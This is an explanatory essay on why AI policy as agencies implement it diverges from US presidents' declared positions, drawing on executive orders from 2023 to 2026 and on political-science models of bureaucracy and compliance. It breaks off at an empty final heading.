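# Why Implemented AI Policy Diverges from Declared Executive Positions

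## Declared positions, implemented policy and the agencies in between

Heads of government announce positions on artificial intelligence (AI) in speeches, plans and signed orders. Officials in departments, licensing offices and testing centres then write rules, decide on licences, test AI models and spend money, and their actions can differ from the announced positions. Political scientists have studied such differences since the 1960s. The United States is the main case here because its agencies control exports of the chips that developers in many countries use to train AI models, and because two presidents since 2023 have declared sharply different AI policies.

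A declared position is what a head of government, or that person's office, publicly says policy is, in a speech, order, plan or strategy. Implemented policy is what agencies do: the rules they have in force, the licences they grant, the tests they run, the money they spend and the penalties they impose. The implementation gap is the difference between the two on a given date. The term does not imply that officials are at fault. A gap can open because officials stall, because a court blocks them, because Congress gave them no money, or because the president has changed course while they are still carrying out an earlier instruction.

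### What US presidents have declared since 2023

- 30 October 2023. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He made it federal policy to "advance and govern" AI under eight principles, beginning with safety and security. The commerce secretary had 90 days to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. Until the department set its own threshold, that meant mainly models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, had 270 days to write guidelines on testing.
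- 20 January 2025. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. It was one of 78 entries in the list of revocations in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), or Executive Order 14148. The Federal Register (2025) carries a further order, 14179, which Trump signed three days later. In it he declared a policy of "global AI dominance" and gave three advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving it. Trump later credited this second order with the revocation, but his own letter to the Speaker of the House in March 2025 names the first. The letter is right, since the second order already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110".
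- 23 July 2025. The plan appeared as the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), over the signatures of the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. Its stated aim was to "articulate policy recommendations". Lawyers writing in McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025) call its contents "nonbinding policy goals".
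- 11 December 2025. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws, with the text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order voids no state law. Under it the attorney general must challenge such laws in court, the commerce secretary must list the "onerous" ones and try to cut those states off from part of a broadband fund, and two White House advisers must draft a bill that would override them.
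- 2 June 2026. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to their strongest models. Fortune (2026) reported that the government would have 30 days to review a system. In the official text the period is "up to 30 days", and it ends when the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", a chosen group of early users, and not when the public gets it.
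- 29 September 2026. Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement.

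The list is far from complete. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025) also lists a June 2025 order and the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which directs the Energy Department and other science agencies to adopt AI.

### Why the two are hard to compare

Some instructions are too vague for anyone to tell whether an official has obeyed them. In the June 2026 order, Trump gave the secretary of war 30 days to "prioritize" the cyber defence of the department's systems by "taking appropriate and expeditious action", which almost any activity would satisfy. He also gave the treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but in that case an outsider can at least check whether it exists. The September accord is vague in another way, because its supporters read it differently. *Trump's AI "constitution"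 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump called it "morally binding".

Almost every order also ends by requiring officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". An agency that does nothing because Congress gave it no money is therefore, strictly, within the declared position. Most readers would still call that a gap, and it makes sense to count it as one and then ask what caused it.

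A declared position can also contain conflicting aims. On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump ordered the commerce secretary to set up a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, including chips. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), the packages must comply with export controls, which an office under the same secretary writes and administers. Officials can therefore cite the president both when they help to arrange a chip sale and when they refuse one.

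Declared positions also change. Trump was due to sign an order on advanced models at an event with technology executives on 21 May 2026. He cancelled the signing because he disliked the text and, according to Fortune, told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Twelve days later he signed the June order. An official who spent those weeks preparing a voluntary review process would have fallen out of step with the president and then back into step without doing anything differently.

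Over a longer period, executive positions can partly return to earlier ones. The Democratic senator Mark Warner called parts of Trump's June order "a rehash" of Biden's 2023 order, the Eastern Mirror reported. He had a point about the aim, since both presidents wanted the government to learn early what powerful models can do in cyberattacks. But Biden used a defence-production law to make developers report, whereas Trump asked for volunteers and ruled out any mandatory licence.

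Implemented policy can also be hidden from the public. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026), advocacy groups urged Trump to publish the framework that officials had written under the June order. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this nominally voluntary arrangement is the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime". If so, implemented policy contradicts the president's own text. But without the framework, outsiders have to judge from company announcements and leaks. Much of export licensing is no easier to observe, because the law keeps individual applications confidential.

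### From a speech to a penalty

Policy instruments differ in how firmly they bind anyone outside the government. A speech binds nobody, and it has an effect only if an aide turns it into a written instruction or an official decides to act on it. A strategy or action plan goes a little further because it sets out tasks, but agency heads still have to take up those tasks and find the staff and money for them.

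An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to officials, who must follow it as far as the law allows. Some orders achieve their purpose as soon as they are signed, as the revocation of January 2025 did. More often, an order affects a company or a state only after officials take several further steps. Under the December 2025 order, the commerce secretary had 90 days to identify onerous state laws. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, then had 90 days from the list's publication to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national disclosure standard for AI models.

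The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that prepares the president's budget and oversees agency management, uses memoranda to direct how agencies buy and use technology. Under Biden, it issued two on AI, one about use and one about purchasing. In January 2025, Trump gave the office 60 days to revise them. A revised memorandum has little effect until each agency changes its own procedures and contracts.

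Regulations bind people and firms outside government, but only once they are final. A proposed rule is a draft that an agency publishes for comment, usually after other departments have had a chance to object and the budget office has reviewed it. The agency must then consider the comments and issue a final version. In 2023 Biden told the commerce secretary to "propose regulations" requiring cloud-computing firms to report foreign customers training large models. The department could follow that instruction by publishing a proposed rule, without giving the firms any new duty.

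An interim final rule takes legal effect before the agency collects public comments. Agencies normally need a good reason to skip comment beforehand. Export-control law exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of those controls, from most such procedures, so BIS can move quickly once the other departments and the budget office have approved the text.

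A licence decision applies a rule to one exporter's sale. The company must apply, BIS staff must send the application to the Defense, State and Energy departments for their views, and BIS then grants the licence, with or without conditions, or refuses it. Enforcement comes last and requires BIS agents to find a violation and government lawyers to bring a charge, which the company may settle or fight. A criminal case also needs Justice Department prosecutors.

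Presidents announce AI policy but are far removed from the licensing and penalty decisions that implement it. Their appointees, however, can bypass the usual process. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that in June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on one AI company, Anthropic, by letter.

### The agencies

Ten bodies implement most AI policy. The table lists the law or decision each is based on, its main purpose and the people it usually deals with.

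| Body | Legal basis | Main purpose | Usual clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS (Commerce) | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Control of exports that have military as well as civilian uses | Chip makers, electronics and aerospace exporters |
| NIST (Commerce) | Act of 1901 founding the National Bureau of Standards, its earlier name | Measurement and voluntary standards, with no general power to regulate | Manufacturers, laboratories, standards bodies |
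| The testing centre (inside NIST) | Commerce Department decision of 2023 | Voluntary testing of advanced AI models | AI developers |
| Defense Department | National Security Act of 1947, as amended, and yearly defence acts | Armed forces and their equipment | The services, weapons and software suppliers |
| State Department | Act of 1789; Arms Export Control Act of 1976 | Diplomacy, and licences for arms exports | Foreign governments, arms makers |
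| Energy Department | Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977 | Energy, nuclear weapons, national laboratories | Laboratory contractors, energy firms |
| Treasury Department | Act of 1789; emergency-powers law of 1977 for most sanctions | Public finances, financial stability, sanctions | Banks and investors |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | Defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 | Coordination of cybersecurity policy from the White House | Other agencies, infrastructure operators |
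| Office of Science and Technology Policy (the White House science office) | Science policy act of 1976 | Advice to the president, coordination of research | Research agencies, universities |
| Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (the budget office's rule reviewers) | Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980; a 1993 executive order on rule review | Review of significant draft rules | Agencies that write rules, and the groups that lobby on them |

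The testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, and gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency, the Defense Department's signals-intelligence service, uses classified tests to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security secretaries lead the work and need only consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST. Two sets of officials therefore have overlapping instructions to examine the same companies' models.

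Companies deal with several agencies at once. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the testing centre examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). That same month the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, which the White House lists among the president's achievements in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) describes 24 technology companies meeting the energy secretary and the president's science adviser about the Genesis Mission. A company with a concern can therefore choose which agency to take it to. When Amazon was worried about the safety of Anthropic's models, it went to the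 treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who, as Axios points out, does not directly oversee AI testing.

### Four kinds of gap

Suppose a president orders a department to open a public register of dangerous AI models by June. The gap can take four forms.

- The department does not carry out the order: it never opens a register.
- It carries out the order late: the register opens fourteen months after the deadline.
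- It reshapes the order on the way: the register opens on time but lists only models whose makers volunteer them.
- It continues after the order has gone: a new president cancels the register, and staff go on updating it.

An agency that is late and one that is refusing look the same until the work appears, so a judgment made in July may be wrong by the following summer. Reshaping an order is the hardest to establish because it depends on what the president meant, and loose wording lets officials claim that their version is what he asked for. Officials can add to an order as well as cut it down, for instance by keeping unregistered models off the market.

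Policy that outlives an order does not always diverge from the new president's position. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he told two advisers to review the actions agencies had taken under it rather than cancelling them all. He later told agency heads to "suspend, revise, or rescind" the ones that stood in the way of his policy. Until an agency head did so, a guideline from 2024 could stay in use without anyone disobeying him. Biden's order had also amended a 2015 order declaring a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Trump chose to keep that emergency in effect, and confirmed this in his March 2025 letter to the House.

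## Why governments do not act as one

Political scientists worked out the main explanations for the implementation gap long before any president had an AI policy. Their best-known case is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when President John F. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade after an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. In the RAND paper *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) explained the blockade in three ways, each based on a different idea of what a government is. A shorter version appeared in the American Political Science Review in 1969, and the book *Essence of Decision* followed in 1971. Two further explanations come from a study of a disappointing jobs programme in California and from economists' work on how one person gets another to act for them.

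### A single rational actor

Most people explain what a country does as they would explain what a person does, by asking what it was trying to achieve. An analyst who does this treats the government as one decision-maker with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of where each option leads. Assuming that the government picks the option that best serves its goals, the analyst can infer its purpose from its actions.

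On this view, Kennedy's advisers weighed six courses of action and found the blockade the best. Doing nothing would have left the missiles in place, and so would diplomatic pressure while talks went on. A secret approach to the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, was pointless because Soviet troops controlled the missiles. An invasion would have meant fighting some 20,000 Soviet soldiers, and an air strike would have killed Russians and might not have destroyed every missile. The blockade was firm but not yet violent, left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and took place in waters where the US Navy was far stronger.

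An implementation gap is hard to explain on this view, because a single actor cannot disobey itself. If the view is right, either the president's aims have changed since the announcement or he deliberately announced one thing and did another, perhaps to mislead a rival or please an audience. Presidents do both, so an investigator should consider these explanations before more complicated ones.

### Organizational routine

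In Allison's second account, a president relies on large organizations to sail the ships and fly the aircraft. These organizations follow routines, which are standing procedures for handling their work, and the routines limit what they can do quickly. Allison compared this with American football, where the quarterback chooses a play that the team has already practised, and the players run it rather than improvising or each doing what they think best. By this reasoning, the best forecast of what an organization will do tomorrow is what it is doing today.

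One of his examples is the timing of the discovery. On 4 October 1962 the committee that approved flights by U-2 spy planes decided to photograph western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles did not take place until 14 October. Nobody involved wanted to leave the president uninformed, but in the meantime the State Department pressed for something less risky, such as drones, and the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) argued about whose pilots should fly. The Air Force won, and its pilots then had to train on the CIA's specially modified planes.

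Routines also shaped Kennedy's options. He at first wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. Air Force planners, who already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro, instead proposed at least 500 sorties against missile sites, storage depots, airports and the artillery facing the American base at Guantanamo. They had classed the missiles as "mobile" and so insisted on extensive bombing. A general told Kennedy that even a surgical strike would be at most 90% effective. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts re-examined the question and found that the Soviets would need six days to move the missiles. The small strike had been feasible, but Kennedy had already chosen the blockade.

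In Allison's third example, the president gave the order directly. The British ambassador suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time to think. Kennedy agreed and issued the instruction over the Navy's protests. Published accounts treated the matter as settled, but Allison checked them against ship movements. The first boarding took place 180 miles northeast of Nassau, which by his calculation put the destroyer on the Navy's original line, about 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba. He concluded that the line had not moved and that Kennedy probably had to let one or more Soviet ships through instead. He admitted that this account was "somewhat speculative", and a great deal of evidence has come out since, so the story is best taken as an illustration. His method of comparing what the order required with records of where the ships actually were is still a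 good one.

From cases like these Allison drew several expectations about how agencies carry out instructions.

- Staff will do the part of a task that they already know how to do.
- A project that needs several agencies to coordinate precisely will probably fail.
- A task far from an agency's normal work will rarely come out as its designers intended.
- Officials will resist an instruction that conflicts with their agency's existing goals.
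- Leaders will receive incomplete and distorted information from each agency about its share of the problem.
- An agency will keep a programme going after its costs have overtaken its benefits.

Hundreds of people cannot act together without routines, and an agency that follows a procedure does better on average than one that treats every case afresh. But routines work badly in unusual cases, and a new presidential priority is usually an unusual case. Agencies mostly learn slowly, and Allison thought that they changed dramatically only after a major crisis. Even Franklin Roosevelt, whom Allison considered a master at handling agencies, said that trying to change the Navy was like "punching a feather bed".

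### Bargaining among officials

Even if every agency did exactly what its leaders told it to do, the leaders might disagree. Bureaucratic politics is the view that government action results from bargaining among officials whose policy positions reflect the offices they hold. No single official decides the result, which may be a compromise that none of them would have proposed.

Kennedy's advisers, a group known as the ExCom, disagreed about what the problem was. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, at first thought the missiles changed little, because "a missile is a missile" wherever it stands. The military chiefs saw a chance to remove Castro. The president's brother Robert, the attorney general, feared that a surprise air strike would look like Pearl Harbor. Kennedy, who had publicly promised there would be no offensive missiles in Cuba, wanted strong action.

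Once McNamara understood that President Kennedy would insist on a forceful response, he and his deputy put forward the blockade as a fallback. Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel and speechwriter, joined them. The president trusted these advisers most and found the supporters of an air strike less congenial. The Air Force's mistaken estimate then settled the choice in favor of the blockade. Allison thought that if the crisis had come eighteen months earlier, before Robert Kennedy and Sorensen had joined the inner circle on security matters, the president would most probably have chosen an air strike.

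Allison summed up part of this account as "where you stand depends on where you sit". He illustrated it with a late-1940s dispute over the B-36 bomber. An admiral called the plane "a bad gamble with national security", while the Air Force secretary said it could destroy distant targets that armies might need years to reach. Each man probably believed what he said. Allison considered the saying most reliable for budgets and weapons purchases. It is much less reliable elsewhere, and nobody applying it would expect a defense secretary to argue against bombing, as McNamara did. Officials bring earlier commitments, friendships and temperaments to a job, and these can outweigh the interests of the office.

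Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, did the most to explain what an office's interests are. He and Allison wrote in 1972 that senior officials care chiefly about the health of their organization, which "depends on maintaining influence, fulfilling its missions ..." (quoted in E-International Relations' *Allison’s Slow “Waltz” with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*). An agency's mission is the task that its law, staff and clients lead it to treat as its main purpose. Money is only part of that health. Kennedy's first defence budget gave the Air Force about 4% more than before, but its leaders still protested because their share of the total had fallen. According to Brookings' summary of Halperin's book *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, a decision that looks like a deliberate attempt to influence another country may be "a shaky compromise between rival elements" of the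 government.

Compromise also causes problems later, when officials have to act on it. A leader who needs several departments to agree often has to leave the decision vague, so that each can accept it for its own reasons. But officials need clear instructions to carry it out, and when the text is vague, it is hard to prove that an official is stalling. The vague deadlines and loose verbs in executive orders may therefore be necessary to get the orders signed.

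### The chain of clearances

*Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published in 1973) examines a project that hardly anyone opposed. The Economic Development Administration, a federal agency, had money to build an aircraft hangar and a terminal in Oakland, California. A private company was to lease the terminal, expand and hire minority workers. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts that Congress had supplied the funds and local leaders seemed willing, but after several years almost nothing had happened.

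Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky attribute this to the number of agreements the project needed. They counted 70 clearances, which are separate approvals that a decision needs before it can go ahead. If each clearance has the same chance *p* of being granted, and one office's answer does not affect another's, the chance of getting all *n* clearances is *pⁿ*, or *p*⁷⁰ for this project.

| Chance of each clearance | Chance of all 70 | Clearances needed to bring the odds below half |
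|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 49% | 69 |
| 95% | about 3% | 14 |
| 90% | about 1 in 1,600 | 7 |
| 80% | about 1 in 6 million | 4 |

Even when each office has a 95% chance of agreeing, a project that needs 70 clearances nearly always fails. Few federal decisions need that many, but the last column shows how few are enough to hurt a project's chances. Clearances also take time, even when every office agrees. If each took a week and they ran one after another, 70 would take sixteen months, and a 90-day deadline would leave room for only twelve.

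The calculation's obvious weakness is that federal programmes do sometimes work. Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 by dropping the assumption of independence and taking into account that managers ask again when an office refuses. Suppose each attempt has a 95% chance of approval and managers get a second attempt. The chance that an office refuses both times is then 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), and the chance of getting all 70 clearances rises from 3% to about 84%.

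Bowen also pointed out that managers can package clearances together. If they combine 70 into ten packages, each with a 95% chance of approval, they succeed about 60% of the time. They can also seek the most influential clearances first, so that each approval makes other offices more likely to agree. Or they can drop the parts of the policy that need the hardest clearances. Dropping them makes it more likely that something gets finished, but it changes the order, which is itself a form of implementation gap.

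Neither calculation settles how often policies fail. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the probability estimates and concluded that the original model fits only one special kind of implementation process. *The thesis of incongruent implementation* (Hupe, 2011) reported that policy-makers still commonly held the underlying view, although researchers had hardly investigated it since Bowen's critique. The more modest claim that holds up is that, other things being equal, more separate approvals mean more delay and more chances to stop or alter a policy. A manager with the time and authority to keep asking for approval can undo much of the damage.

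### Principals and agents

Economists call someone who gives an instruction a principal and someone who carries it out an agent. A president is a principal to a department head, who is in turn a principal to the staff below. At every level, the agent may have different aims and knows things the principal does not, and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. Suppose a president tells an office to decide applications as fast as security allows. Only the staff know how fast that is. If they take six months, the president cannot tell from that alone whether they were careful, short-staffed or opposed to the policy.

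This ignorance becomes a problem when officials' aims differ from the president's. Suppose an official gains *b* by ignoring an instruction, the chance that someone notices is *q*, and the penalty is *f*. A purely self-interested official will comply only if *q × f* is at least as large as *b*. If White House aides check one decision in fifty, the penalty has to be at least fifty times the gain. Civil-service protections limit the penalty, and the size of the White House staff limits how many decisions it can check. Most officials are not purely self-interested, and many comply because they think they should, but the formula shows why presidents rely so heavily on deadlines and written reports, which make noncompliance easier to notice.

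Monitoring also changes which instructions officials follow. A report's deadline is easy to check, so the report tends to arrive on time, but it is much harder to check whether the analysis behind it was serious. Companies and advocacy groups do some of the monitoring for free by complaining, but only about what hurts them. An agency may therefore comply fully where its critics are watching and do little elsewhere.

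A president can also try to remove the difference in aims by appointing loyal people, but they may lack the expertise to decide well. In a simple model, the best decision depends on facts that only an expert can work out, and the president's loss is the square of the distance between the agency's decision and the one the president would have wanted with full knowledge. An expert who reads the facts perfectly but whose preference lies a distance *d* from the president's will always miss by *d*, so the loss is *d²*. A loyal appointee who shares the president's aims but cannot read the facts does best to aim for the average case, and the average loss is then the variance of the facts, *v*. The president does better with the loyal appointee only when *d²* is greater than *v*. If *d* is 2 and *v* is 9, the expert's loss is 4 and the loyalist's average loss is 9, so the president should choose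 the expert despite the disagreement.

Real candidates are rarely at either extreme, and some are both loyal and expert. But the trade-off between loyalty and expertise is sharper in technical work, where the facts vary widely from case to case. It can also worsen over time, because specialists who expect their superiors to ignore them have less reason to keep their knowledge up to date, and those with good offers elsewhere may leave. A loyal department head still depends on the staff for information, so the appointment only moves the original problem down one level. Allison also noticed that the head of an organization has to show some sympathy for its outlook to motivate it, and that a loyal appointee may therefore end up advocating for the agency.

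This account's weakest assumption is that the president is the only principal. Congress writes the laws that govern an agency and sets its budget, and the courts decide what those laws allow. An official who declines a presidential instruction because a statute forbids it is acting as Congress's agent, not shirking. The account also assumes that the president has a settled position for officials to follow.

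### Objections to Allison, and what survives them

In *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond examined each of Allison's models by asking how many decision-makers it has, whether they share the same goals, whether they are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. They concluded that the rational-actor model is too simple because it leaves out a central feature of international relations, each state's uncertainty about what its rivals can and will do. They found the bargaining model too complicated in some respects. They also wrote that many of Allison's propositions do not follow from his assumptions, and that several of the ones about routines are false on purely logical grounds.

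They also showed that the routine and bargaining models overlap, since both can describe many officials with conflicting goals, limited powers of calculation and incomplete information. Allison's own paper is an example. He first uses the ten days between the U-2 decision and the U-2 flight to illustrate routine, and later attributes them to reluctance and bargaining among the members of the committee. The delay alone therefore can't show which model is right, and an investigator needs more specific evidence.

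Bendor and Hammond still thought Allison's first instincts were sound, and they wanted scholars to separate his models more clearly before trying to combine them. Their four questions also cover a case he neglected, in which officials share the same goals but can still fail because each sees a different part of the situation and nobody has worked out who should tell what to whom. An implementation gap therefore does not prove that anyone opposed the policy.

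Stephen Krasner made the most important political objection in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972). He argued that the president is not just one bargainer among many, because he chooses the others. The president appoints and can dismiss department heads, and he decides who attends which meetings. Kennedy picked the members of the ExCom himself, including his brother and his speechwriter, who turned the group towards a blockade. In Krasner's view, agencies act independently mainly when the president is not paying attention, and what he pays attention to depends on his values. Krasner also worried that explaining results by bureaucracy would give presidents an excuse and lead voters to judge them on managerial skill instead of their aims and values.

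Krasner's point limits how much routine and bargaining can explain, but they still explain a good deal. A president can override any official but cannot watch all of them, and most implementation consists of decisions that never reach him. E-International Relations' *'Almost Perfect'* similarly concludes that the president can rise above his officials' conflicts, though not without constraint. *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments*, an article on the foreign-policy failures of the Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson years, attributes some decisions "squarely to the President" but as often as not finds the explanation in the interests, procedures and convictions of the bureaucracy. If Krasner is right, gaps between declared and implemented policy should be small on the few matters a president follows closely and wider on the many he delegates. A large gap on a matter he follows closely would need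 another explanation, most obviously a change of mind.

Barton Bernstein, a historian at Stanford, reviewed the second edition of *Essence of Decision*, which Allison wrote with Philip Zelikow in 1999. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2000), he accepted that the book had been influential but argued that the new edition failed to explain the missile crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved. This criticism is serious because readers know the book's models almost entirely through that one case, and it is a reason not to cite the crisis as proof that governments work in these ways. It matters less to anyone who uses the models as a list of things to look for. Hoyt, writing after most of these criticisms, still found bureaucratic politics the most visible and fully developed framework for describing how foreign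 policy gets made.

### Evidence to look for

An investigator should first check whether a court, a statute or a missing appropriation stopped the agency, because these explanations may then be unnecessary. Studies that count how many presidential orders agencies carry out can show how common gaps are, but finding the cause of a particular gap requires the details of that case.

| Explanation | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
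|---|---|---|
| Organizational routine | Deadlines pass while staffing, forms and procedures stay as they were before the order. Orders that nobody opposes run late too. | The agency handles other unfamiliar tasks on time. |
| Bargaining among officials | Successive drafts change as departments gain or lose influence. The final text contains terms that no department first proposed. | The departments agreed from the start, or the president dictated the text. |
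| Chain of clearances | Work stops at particular approvals, and speeds up when someone merges or removes them. | One office had full power to act and did not. |
| Principal and agent | Officials report progress that other records contradict, or do the visible tasks and skip the rest. Compliance improves when someone inspects. | Officials told the White House openly what they were not doing, and why. |
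| A president who changed course | A new presidential statement, order or private instruction comes before the change in what the agency does. | The agency departs from the position while the president still holds to it. |

The dates usually matter most in telling these explanations apart. If the agency responsible for the imaginary register of dangerous AI models, which opened fourteen months late, never hired anyone to run it, and its other new programmes were also late, routine is the likely cause. If the draft rules grew stricter or looser each time a different department took the lead, bargaining is more likely. If staff told the White House every month that the register was nearly ready when they had not begun, they were taking advantage of the president's inability to see their work. If the president told a group of executives in the second month that the register could wait, the officials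 who then stopped work were following him, even if the signed order still required them to continue.

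## How often agencies carry out presidential orders

Political scientists, lawyers and auditors have measured how often agencies carry out presidential orders. Their results range from under 3% to 100%, mostly because they counted different things. The lowest figure covers only orders that led to a new regulation, and the highest covers thirteen tasks that auditors picked from the work under a single order.

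### Orders that lead to a rule

*“Do This! Do That!” and Nothing Will Happen* (Kennedy, 2014) was one of the first attempts to measure statistically how often agencies carry out presidential orders. The title comes from Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower would give orders as president the way he had in the Army and see no result. Joshua Kennedy, a political scientist, followed orders through ten agencies from 1989 to 2011. He searched the government's official journal and its code of regulations for final rules that cited an order as part of their authority, and counted each one as a response. The chance that any single order would get a response was just under 2.5%.

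That figure greatly understates compliance, as Kennedy pointed out, because many orders do not call for a rule. An order to set up a temporary advisory committee, for example, is carried out once the committee exists. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws called for no final rule, so Kennedy's measure would count it as ignored even if officials had finished every task on time. The count also seems to include agencies that an order never mentioned, since the rate is higher when the order names the agency.

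| What the order does | Chance that the agency issues a rule citing it |
|---|---|
| Any order | just under 2.5% |
| Names the agency | about 8.5% |
| Asks for a formal rule | about 35% |
| Names the agency and asks for a formal rule | over 67% |

The last row is the fairest test of whether agencies obey. When a president told a named agency to write a rule, no rule citing the order appeared nearly a third of the time. Even that figure may overstate disobedience, because an agency can write the rule without citing the order, or finish it after the researcher stops looking.

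Kennedy also found that agencies responded less often the further their head stood from the president politically, as the principal-and-agent account predicts. Having many specialised sub-agencies made no difference, and neither did the political leaning of the agency as a whole, so conservative agencies responded to liberal presidents about as often as to conservative ones.

Agencies with a larger share of political appointees, however, responded less. Kennedy suggests that presidents who choose staff for loyalty get weaker managers, but he did not measure competence and called the explanation speculative. Causation could also run the other way, if presidents send more appointees to agencies they already expect to resist.

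### Who writes the order

Agencies often draft the presidential orders they later carry out. For his book *By Executive Order*, the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige drew a random sample of 544 of the nearly 5,850 orders issued from 1937 through 2004, according to a review on Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. Agencies outside the president's own office had written 44% to 49% of the sample almost entirely, according to a second review on the blog. An agency that drafts its own instructions usually wants to follow them, so a high rate of compliance is weak evidence that presidents control agencies.

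Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025) combined the two lines of work in *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*. They studied 103 orders issued between 1988 and 2004, again treated a final rule as the response, and tested what made a final rule more or less likely.

- Agencies responded more often to specific instructions than to general ones.
- They responded more often when they had the capacity to do what the order asked.
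- Agencies with enough influence to refuse responded less often.
- Taking part in the drafting made little difference by itself.
- Insulation from the president mattered in combination with drafting. An insulated agency is one whose structure protects it from presidential control, for instance through commissioners who serve fixed terms. These agencies responded less than others to orders that the White House had written without them.

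The last finding suggests that leaving an independent commission out of the drafting makes it less likely to carry out the order, while leaving out a department matters less because the president can replace its head.

Executive orders drafted by White House staff also tend to leave agencies more freedom in using their authority than orders drafted by agencies. Benn (2024), in *Unilateral Action Reconsidered*, scored 1,641 presidential directives on how much authority each gave to agencies and how much freedom it left them in using it. She then compared the scores of more than 500 executive orders with Rudalevige's records of who had written them. She found this difference even among orders of similar importance, and it held over time and under both parties. White House staff probably know less about the details and so leave them open. Since agencies respond more to specific instructions,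 a president who has White House staff draft an order may end up with one that officials can more easily neglect.

Congress also held more hearings on orders that gave agencies more authority and more freedom to interpret them, whether or not the president's party controlled Congress. Benn found this by matching 1,420 orders issued between 1970 and 2021 with 362 committee hearings on how agencies were carrying them out. Committees may therefore influence how officials interpret loosely worded orders.

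### Orders a president expects to fail

These counts cover only the orders that presidents chose to issue. *Presidential directives in a resistant bureaucracy* (Acs, 2020) shows why this matters, using a formal model in which a president can dismiss appointees but not career officials, and cannot see how much each contributed to a directive's success.

Suppose, for illustration, that a directive succeeds 90% of the time when both the appointee and the career staff work hard at it, 50% of the time when only one of them does, and 10% of the time when neither does. An appointee who expects to be dismissed after a failure has a good reason to work hard, but career staff who dislike the policy have no such reason, so the president should expect success about half the time. When the directive fails, he cannot tell whether the appointee didn't work hard or was unlucky.

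A president who expects agencies to resist will hold some orders back, ask for less in others and give tasks to the agencies most likely to do them. The orders that are issued are therefore more likely to succeed, and their success rate overstates what a president could get by ordering whatever he liked. Acs illustrates the model with two instructions to different agencies in Bill Clinton's 1993 order on the review of regulations. Compliance has been uneven. Two instructions cannot test the model, but they fit the idea that presidents consider likely resistance when choosing which agencies to instruct.

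### The first AI orders, line by line

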